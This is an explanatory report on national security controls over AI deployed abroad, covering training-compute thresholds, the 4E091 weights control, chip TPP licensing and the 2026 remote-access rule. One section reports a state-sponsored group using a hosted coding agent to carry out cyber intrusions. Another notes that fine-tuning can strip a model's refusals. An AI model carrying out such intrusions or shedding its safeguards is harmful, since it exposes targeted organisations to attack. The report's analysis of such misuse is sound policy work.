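# Compute Thresholds, Export Licences and Model Risk Assessment as National Security Controls on AI Deployed Abroad

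## What governments fear from AI deployed abroad, and the tools they have

National security controls on AI deployed abroad limit which foreign countries, companies and people may obtain or use advanced AI models and the chips that run them. Governments rely on three tools: thresholds that single out models or chips by computing power, export licences, and tests of how dangerous a model is. A few firms in the United States and China produce the most capable models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*), and the United States has written most of the law.

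### Weights, training and hosting

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, the developer starts with arbitrary weights, runs huge quantities of text and other data through the program, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The usual measure of this effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Running the finished model takes far less computing per request, though serving millions of people still requires large data centres. Without its weights, a model produces meaningless output. According to Today's General Counsel's *Understanding New Export Controls on Advanced Computer Components and AI Model Weights*, this is why US officials came to see the weights as the thing to control.

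Training and running AI models both require specialised chips, and American companies dominate the supply. *Beyond Chips*, a review of US export policy by the think tank American Action Forum, puts their share of the world's AI computing capacity at 96 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67 per cent. This gives the US government some leverage over data centres abroad.

A developer can offer a model to the public in two main ways. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and let users send requests over the internet. ChatGPT and Claude are hosted models of this kind. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this in July 2026 when it announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Lawyers call a model whose weights stay private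 "closed-weight". A "frontier model" is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, open or closed.

The host of a model can log requests, refuse some of them and close a user's account. When people run a copy on their own machines, no host does this, and they can retrain the copy at modest cost to behave differently. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, raised both points in 2024. It also identified benefits of open weights, which reduce the market power of a few large developers and let people use a model without giving anyone their data.

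### Four kinds of deployment abroad

"Deployment abroad" can mean chips in a foreign data centre, weights stored in another country, foreigners using a hosted model, or weights that anyone can download. Quillmere, a hypothetical American developer, has trained a frontier model at home and now wants foreign business.

Suppose Quillmere ships 10,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia but has not yet put anything on them. The US government no longer has physical control of the chips, and its inspectors need Malaysia's agreement to enter the site. Someone could move the chips to a prohibited buyer, which export officials call diversion, or the operator could rent spare capacity to a firm that could not lawfully buy them. The chips can train or run any model, so the risk depends little on how dangerous Quillmere's own model is.

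Quillmere then copies its weights onto the Malaysian servers so that customers in Asia get faster answers. The company still decides who may use the model, but thieves now have a second place to attack. They need to succeed only once, because neither Quillmere nor the US government can get stolen weights back. A Malaysian court could also order the server operator to hand over the weights.

A bank in Jakarta, meanwhile, uses the model from Quillmere's servers in Oregon. The chips and weights stay in the United States, and only the model's answers go abroad. Quillmere can cut the bank off in minutes, and the government can try to make it do so, but neither has any say over how the bank uses the answers it has received. Quillmere may also be wrong about who the customer is, since an account in a bank's name could belong to somebody else.

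Finally, Quillmere publishes the weights. It can no longer cut off a user by closing an account, and if testers discover a dangerous ability a month later, it cannot recall the model. The remaining practical limit is that a downloader needs enough chips to run the model, and governments can still control chips.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, in the mid-2020s, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Over the same years, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top chip importers. Such renting is a form of remote access, the use of chips or a model over a network without receiving the hardware, software or weights. A Chinese company could combine remote access with a downloaded model by renting chips in Malaysia to run it, and a control that covered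 only shipments to China would not apply.

### The exposures

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses, published the US government's fullest official list of dangers from AI. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) drew on an intelligence assessment to name four: advanced military and intelligence uses, help for non-experts who want to build weapons of mass destruction, powerful offensive cyber operations, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance.

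Cyberattack is the danger best documented in public. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, detected a group using its coding agent, a version of Claude that carries out programming tasks by itself, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each operation.

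The percentages are the company's own estimates, based on activity on its service. The model also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. Its output included passwords that did not work and public information presented as secret, so people had to check the results. Woodward and Rogoyski report that outside analysts found the tools unsophisticated and thought the volume and coordination of the work were new.

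The group used a hosted model, which is the important fact for export policy because it needed only accounts, not smuggled chips or stolen weights. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could see the traffic, and over ten days it banned the accounts and warned victims, though by then the campaign was well under way. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no developer would have had logs to examine.

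Models have since improved at this kind of work. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding from March 2026 that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated corporate attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. In July 2026, British and American government testers reported that the strongest closed models finished a 32-step simulated intrusion in six or seven out of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 finished it in one. The testers had switched off system-level safeguards on the closed models, so the result measures ability rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

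Governments worry that a model could replace the training needed to make weapons, which few people have. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could provide protocols and troubleshooting to someone who would otherwise fail. This was a judgement about what models would be able to do as they improved. Because a small group could do great damage with such help, governments fear misuse by people in friendly countries as well as hostile ones.

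A rival state does not need an American model for military use if it can train its own, so controlling its access to chips matters most. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its October 2022 controls as limits on China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

A rival can also avoid the cost of training a model by stealing the weights of an existing one or copying some of its ability. The risk of theft explains why rules on foreign data centres include so many security requirements. Those in the January 2025 rule covered ownership, personnel, the supply chain and AI-specific cybersecurity, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Copying is done through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Any customer of a hosted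 model can attempt this, and each question on its own may look like normal use.

Importing states fear losing access to foreign AI models. In June 2026, a US order against foreign use of two Anthropic models led the company to switch them off for everyone, including allied governments. Most countries cannot build replacements themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and note that two countries control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power. They describe this dependence as a future risk, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings that a country can fix without a frontier model.

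### How an export control works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list controlled items and describe them in technical terms. Whether a company needs an export licence to send an item abroad depends on the destination, who will have the item (the end user) and what it will be used for (the end use). Some transactions are covered by a licence exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. Other things fall outside a control altogether. The January 2025 control on model weights, for example, excluded open-weight models and any closed-weight model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

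The sale of an Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip, to a customer in China shows how compute thresholds and export licences work together. The US rules measure a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell chips like the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning applicants should expect a refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

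To qualify for that review, the exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half its shipments for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications. The buyer must screen its own customers, the exporter must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and existing bans on military uses still apply.

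Changing one element changes the answer, even for the same chip. The presumption of denial returns if a seller re-exports the chip to China from a third country, or if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report that BIS repeated in May 2026 that the licence requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, wherever the company operates. Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5 ("restricted countries" for short) trigger this treatment. Group D:5 is the regulations' list of states under a US arms embargo, and includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

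Licences of this sort suit chips, which have a measurable speed and a delivery address. A model's specifications don't show how dangerous it is, so governments also use thresholds on training compute, as a rough sign of ability, and direct tests. The tests try to establish model risk, the harm that a model could enable or cause. This risk can come from a model that works very well, such as one that is good at helping with cyberattacks. In banking, "model risk" instead means the losses a bank suffers when a financial model, such as one that prices loans, contains errors or is misapplied.

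In the United States, such testing before release is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rests on the premise that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" and provides for the government to examine the most capable models before other outside partners do. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that the threshold for deciding which models qualify is classified, so outsiders cannot judge the criteria.

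### US policy from 2022 to 2026

American controls began with hardware. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them. In January 2025 it issued another rule that extended controls to the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models. BIS announced in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, that it would rescind the January rule.

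The June 2026 order to Anthropic went further by covering foreigners' use of a model whose weights had not moved. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the order gives the new term the old one's statutory meaning, so "SI models" in an official text are AI models. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some agencies still using "AI" in December.

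The most recent control covers rented computing power. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of remote computing to companies from restricted countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule formally removed the 2025 control on model weights.

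## Thresholds on the computing power used to train a model

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set by law. A developer that uses more than that number to train a model may have to notify a regulator, test the model or get a licence before sending the weights abroad. Training compute appeals to regulators as a measure because a developer can calculate it from facts about the training run, before anyone has tested the model.

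### Estimating training compute

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in operations. N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses to process any one piece of text. D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model processes during training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Running a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each.

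Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, so N can be much smaller than the total number of parameters. Suppose Quillmere, the hypothetical American developer, builds a model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 400 billion are active for any one token, and trains it on 40 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold that appears in several laws. Training on 42 trillion tokens would raise the estimate to 1.008 × 10^26, just over the threshold.

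So 5 per cent more text can change the model's legal position. The formula is also too rough to settle a case this close, since it leaves out some operations, such as those that relate tokens to one another. Quillmere would need its own training logs and a legal definition of which operations count.

Outsiders rarely know N or D for a leading model, so they estimate the computing power from the hardware. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 operations a second, running for three months at 40 per cent of full speed. That comes to 1.3 × 10^27 operations, and the post's estimate for Anthropic's Mythos model is accordingly "about 1e27". A 50 per cent error in the assumed number of chips would produce a 50 per cent error in the estimate.

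### Who uses which number

Two numbers, 10^25 and 10^26, appear in most of the rules.

| Rule | Threshold | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports its training plans, security measures and test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
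| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk": the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Duties began in August 2025 |
| US export entry 4E091 (January 2025) | 10^26, closed-weight models only | The exporter needs a licence to send the weights abroad | BIS never enforced it and removed it in November 2026 |
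| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | The developer publishes safety information and reports critical incidents, with further duties if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 |

The European threshold creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, but a developer can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below 10^25. The Act also applies to American companies that offer their models in the EU, so it gives importing countries some say over models they did not build. California and New York regulate what developers disclose, wherever their customers are. Of the five rules, only the 2025 export entry used training compute to decide whether a model could leave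 the country.

### The 2025 control on model weights

Every item on the US list of controlled exports has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, and that the licence requirement applied worldwide. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could use a licence exception for most destinations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

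The count included fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also covers weights produced abroad if they came from a data centre with chips subject to US export rules. BIS treated such a model as controlled even after someone had fine-tuned it or compressed its weights.

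4E091 exempted open-weight models, because US export rules do not apply to published software and technology. It also set a relative threshold by exempting any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, as National Law Review describes. Requiring a licence for such a model would have achieved little if anyone could download a comparable one.

In effect, the threshold was 10^26 operations or the most compute used to train any open-weight model, whichever was higher. If a company published an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, Quillmere could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence, and BIS would not have had to amend the rule. The published model did not have to be American, so a Chinese company could have raised the US threshold by publishing a large enough model.

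The test compared training operations, though, even though the reason for it was concern about what models could do. Quillmere's closed model, with its smaller training run, would have been exempt even if it were far more capable than the open one. Quillmere would also have needed to know how much compute the open model took to train. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* advised that developers could classify their own models, using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify them.

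A separate limit applied to closed models that a developer built from open ones. These stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. The two limits are equal when that open-weight model took 10^26 operations to train. If it took 4 × 10^26, a developer could do up to 10^26 operations of additional training without a licence.

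No one found out how well this worked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that in May 2025 BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

### The case for a threshold

The argument for thresholds has four premises: a regulator can know a model's training compute before release, training compute predicts the model's ability, more able models are more dangerous, and a high threshold spares small developers because large training runs are expensive. If all four are true, a regulator can identify the dangerous models early and cheaply.

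A developer can estimate how many operations a run will use months before training starts, because it has to choose the model's size, collect the data and reserve the chips first. Testers, by contrast, need a model that is at least partly trained. Early notice to the government is particularly useful against theft, because officials can ask about a company's security before there are any weights to steal.

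Regulators depend on developers to report how much compute they used to train a model, which AI companies usually keep secret for competitive reasons. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A threshold therefore needs a requirement that developers disclose this figure and some way of checking what they report.

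### Compute as a guide to ability

When a developer keeps its methods fixed and spends more compute, the model gets better in a fairly regular way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this by putting 179 models on one scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests. On that scale GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. They then fitted a simple equation:

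ability = k × ln(F) + b

F is the training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of the training method. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used the same recipe throughout each family and changed the scale. The average k was 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, or roughly 70 per cent of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The extra 2 trillion tokens that took Quillmere's model over 10^26 would add about 0.008 points, which no user would notice.

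A compute threshold makes some sense for separating very large training runs from small ones that use the same methods. But the law has to apply one number over several years to companies whose methods differ a great deal.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the same day that some of these models advanced the frontier and that some had used markedly less computing power. A law that relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations alone would have left out some of the most capable models in the world.

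This is serious evidence against the 10^26 threshold, but weaker evidence against using compute as a measure at all. "Most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models were above the threshold, and the disclosure did not cover where Mythos falls. McCandlish also described computing power as an important foundation for AI research. Besides the final training run, companies use it for experiments and for serving customers, which a threshold on a single model does not count.

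With improved methods, a smaller training run can produce a frontier model. Ho and colleagues found that b, their measure of improved methods, had been rising by about 0.297 a year among leading models. To reach the same ability a year later, a developer could reduce ln(F) by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which divides the compute, F, by roughly six. A model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after that. The compute needed would fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold in about fifteen months.

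The sixfold figure is a central estimate, and the range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50 each year. At the top of that range, training a model to the same ability would take only 2 × 10^24 operations a year later. Much of the uncertainty comes from k. The two older Llama families imply yearly gains of four or five times. Llama 3.1 implies a gain of twenty times, but Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that result.

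*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 system at sorting images into categories had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. At that rate, a fall from 10^26 to 10^25 would take nearly four and a half years. The image-sorting programs were much simpler than today's language models, so this slower rate does not refute the newer estimate, but it suggests that a fixed threshold would need revising within a few years even when efficiency improves slowly.

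The gains from new methods may also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique might save 10 per cent of the computing power at 10^20 operations and 75 per cent at 10^25. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes the same gain at every scale. If Davidson is right that the gains grow with scale, developers near a legal threshold may have gained more from new methods than small laboratories have.

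### Training and use outside the count

Developers can also improve a model in ways that a threshold measures badly, such as reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures from Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. GPT-4o and the later model o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit based on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

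Kaplan was answering a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies use pretraining loss to pace their progress. The comparison applies only partly to compute thresholds. Reinforcement learning uses computing power, so a law that counts all training, as California's does, would include it. A regulator who used 6ND and counted only the pretraining text would miss it. Such a count would also give companies a reason to shift effort into reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes the same problem with limits on pretraining.

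Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data, creates a different difficulty. It can change what a model is good at or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. If someone fine-tunes Quillmere's model on a billion tokens, the formula gives 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or 0.0025 per cent of the original training. Even if a law counts all these operations, the model's total will barely change, although the model may have become much more dangerous.

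When a developer distills another company's model, most of the compute behind the new model is counted toward the original. Suppose a company trains a small model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of answers from Quillmere's model. The training takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, below every general-purpose threshold in the table. Producing the answers takes about 8 × 10^24 more, since running the larger model takes two operations per parameter per token. The total is still below 10^25. A law could also count the compute used to train the original model, but then a modest copy of a frontier model would face the same duties as the frontier model itself. New York's legislature took another approach in a bill it passed in June 2025, which covered distilled copies of frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

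Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the final training run includes only part of the compute that went into them. A regulator applying a compute threshold to these models faces the same problem, with less information than the researchers had.

People can also give a finished model more computing power when they use it, by letting it reason longer before answering or by having it try a problem a hundred times and keeping the best attempt. This often improves test results without changing the weights or the training compute. A threshold on training compute therefore does not capture these gains, however carefully the law defines an operation.

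### Danger and the cost of training

A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. On the tests that Ho and colleagues examined, Claude models did better at programming than their overall ability predicted, and worse at a task that involves recognising places in images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image task. A government worried about cyberattacks cares much more about programming, but it cannot tell from the number of training operations which of the two a model is good at.

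Specialised models are the hardest case for compute thresholds. A model trained on biological sequences might help someone design a pathogen but be useless at everything else. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, a thousandth of the general one. This was a sensible correction, but it required officials to know in advance which type of data was dangerous.

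A model's danger also depends on how its developer releases it. Quillmere would have far less control over its model if it published the weights than if it hosted the model itself, but the training compute is the same either way, and 4E091 exempted published weights. BIS had a legal reason for the exemption, but as a result 4E091 protected American technology more than it limited dangerous abilities.

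A high threshold spares small developers, at least for now. With the H100 figures above, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 16,000 chips for three months. Assuming, for simplicity, that a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $70 million. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, which many start-ups could afford. These estimates leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, so the real cost of a new model is higher.

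As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers will cross any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time.

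A regulator cannot both reduce the paperwork and cover the efficient frontier models that Anthropic described just by changing the compute threshold. Raising it would exempt more of those models, and lowering it to include them would also cover a great many ordinary ones.

### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute to find models that may be risky, and then require notification, tests and risk assessments. The results would determine what the developer has to do. Regulators would update the threshold as the technology changed and combine it with other measures.

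The complaint that compute measures danger badly is less serious if crossing the threshold only requires a developer to file a notice and hand over test results, because including a few harmless models then does little damage. The EU's rule is close to this design, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

The defence is weaker for an export control like 4E091, where crossing the threshold directly triggered a licence requirement. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold could lose foreign business while officials considered its application. A dangerous model below it could go abroad without review, and nobody can recall weights once a buyer has copied them.

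Later tests cannot catch a model that the threshold never selected, which is why Kaplan's disclosure is a problem for the threshold's defenders. The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, impose light duties on most of the models above it, and properly test the few that look dangerous.

A government can revise the threshold regularly, but whether it should raise or lower it depends on its aim. If it wants to stop people getting help with a biological weapon, the dangerous level of ability stays roughly the same, so the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years to cover the same ability. If the government wants to preserve a lead over China, only the newest models matter, and the threshold should track the computing power used to train them. The relative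 test in 4E091 suited this second aim but would have served the first poorly, because it exempted everything below the best open-weight model, regardless of how dangerous the open-weight model was.

### Regulating companies instead

Some of these difficulties disappear if the law regulates the company rather than each model. The company's duties would depend on its revenue, its spending on AI research or its total computing power, and would cover all the models it builds. It could not avoid them by training more efficiently or by moving effort from one stage of training to another. This approach also suits protection against theft, because thieves get in through a company's staff and networks, whichever model they are after.

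Several of Kaplan's own suggestions apply to the whole company. According to IT之家, they include outside auditors who work inside AI companies, a record of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and a waiting period before the company uses a new frontier model to develop the next one. Kaplan would combine these with direct tests of models' abilities.

A rule based on a developer's size also has gaps. A start-up with little revenue could distil a powerful model, and a foreign laboratory with state funding might have no revenue to report. Export officials would still need a description of the controlled model, based on compute or on tests, to know which files require a licence. Quillmere, for example, may own both a frontier model and a small program that translates restaurant menus, and requiring a licence for both would make no sense.

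California combines the two approaches but keeps the problem with compute thresholds. Its heaviest duties apply only to a developer that has both trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in a year. Quillmere has revenue of $2 billion but would be exempt from these duties, because its best model used 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

Anthropic supported the California law and called 10^26 a starting point. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models since June 2026. That threshold would cover Quillmere but not a university that trained a model of the same size, because the rule would exempt small developers based on their size. McCandlish expected the change to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, an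 ability that took 10^26 operations in June 2026 will take fewer than 10^25 by the autumn of 2027.

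## Licences for chips and rented computing power abroad

A training-compute threshold counts the operations used to train one model, while US chip controls are based on how many operations a chip can perform each second, regardless of who owns it or what they run on it. This works reasonably well for shipments, because the manufacturer publishes the chip's speed and the paperwork gives a destination. Renting is harder to control this way because the chips stay where they are while the customers change, but a US rule that took effect in November 2026 is meant to do so.

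### Calculating total processing performance

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, counting each multiplication and each addition separately. Its total processing performance (TPP), which is speed times bit length, is therefore:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

With 8-bit numbers, the same chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from appearing twice as fast just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. The calculation uses the manufacturer's peak figures, although a real training run may reach only 40 per cent of that speed.

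The "aggregate TPP" of a group of chips is the sum of their individual scores. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but reads data from memory faster. The extra speed helps most when a model is writing text, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights. The January 2026 policy on sales to China therefore limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

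### The 2025 plan to ration chips

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have rationed advanced chips across most of the world. National Law Review describes a system with three tiers of countries. Companies in the United States and 18 allied countries would have faced few limits, and restricted countries would have stayed under the existing prohibitions. Each country in between, including India, Israel and Switzerland, would have had a cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) declined to set allocations for later years because it expected the industry and the security risks to change.

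A data-centre operator could avoid the cap by getting approval in advance as a "validated end user". It had to meet strict security conditions, including FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. Small buyers had an easier route. Hogan Lovells describes a licence exception for low volumes that allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) to each customer per year.

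On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It criticised the rule's "burdensome new regulatory requirements" and the strain on diplomatic relations. The rule stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept two parts of the rule, the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips and a licence exception for chip manufacturing.

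During those eighteen months, exporters had to work out which controls still applied. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries remained in force because it was older than the Diffusion Rule.

### H200 sales to China

The January 2026 policy that opened case-by-case review for chip sales to China seems to have been written to fit two products, which the Federal Register (2026) names as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The limit on total processing performance (TPP) is 21,000, just above the MI325X's 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so it stays under the presumption of denial.

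This policy still appears to be in force. The summary of the November 2026 rule lists new controls on data centres, licences for five more countries, changes for chip factories and the end of the Diffusion Rule. None of these changes how BIS reviews H200 sales to China. A Chinese company can still seek the chips through an American exporter, on the conditions set in January, but BIS reviews each application case by case and may refuse it.

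Combined with the other rules, the policy produces odd results. Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants a thousand H200s. If it imports them from the United States, BIS reviews the application case by case. If its subsidiary in Singapore buys them, BIS applies a presumption of denial. If the subsidiary rents them in someone else's large data centre in Singapore, the November rule restores case-by-case review.

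A government trying to keep computing power away from this company would probably not set stricter rules for Singapore than for Shenzhen. One possible defence of the difference is that the January conditions, such as testing by an American laboratory and a limit tied to US sales, are easier to apply to exports shipped directly from the United States.

### The control on rented computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026; RIN 0694-AK50) is an interim final rule. It is already binding, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as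 a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue it.

The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it has "knowledge" that the data centre is giving, or is about to give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. As with chip sales, those companies' foreign subsidiaries count too.

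National Law Review worked out how much hardware it takes to cross the threshold:

| Chip | TPP of each chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The 758 H100s would make a small installation by the industry's standards. They would fill 95 standard servers, which together draw about one megawatt. BIS guidance from May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to data centres above ten megawatts.

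WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception allowed more than twice as much. But that exception limited what a customer could import in a year, while the new threshold limits how much computing power a data centre can provide to restricted companies at any time.

BIS will review applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply. It can also notify a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that specified transactions need a licence. The control covers American operators' data centres abroad, but its text does not cover computing rented from a data centre inside the United States. Under this rule, a Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Oregon without a licence, but not in Norway.

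The restricted countries also include Cambodia, Haiti and Lebanon, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), though none of the three has any prospect of building a frontier model. Chips rented by a Lebanese bank count towards the threshold in the same way as chips rented by a Chinese AI laboratory.

#### Linked data centres

An operator cannot avoid the control simply by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. If it rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Norway and another 400 in Sweden, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP and the two together provide 12.7 million. The combined figure applies if the sites are "linked", which means that a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system.

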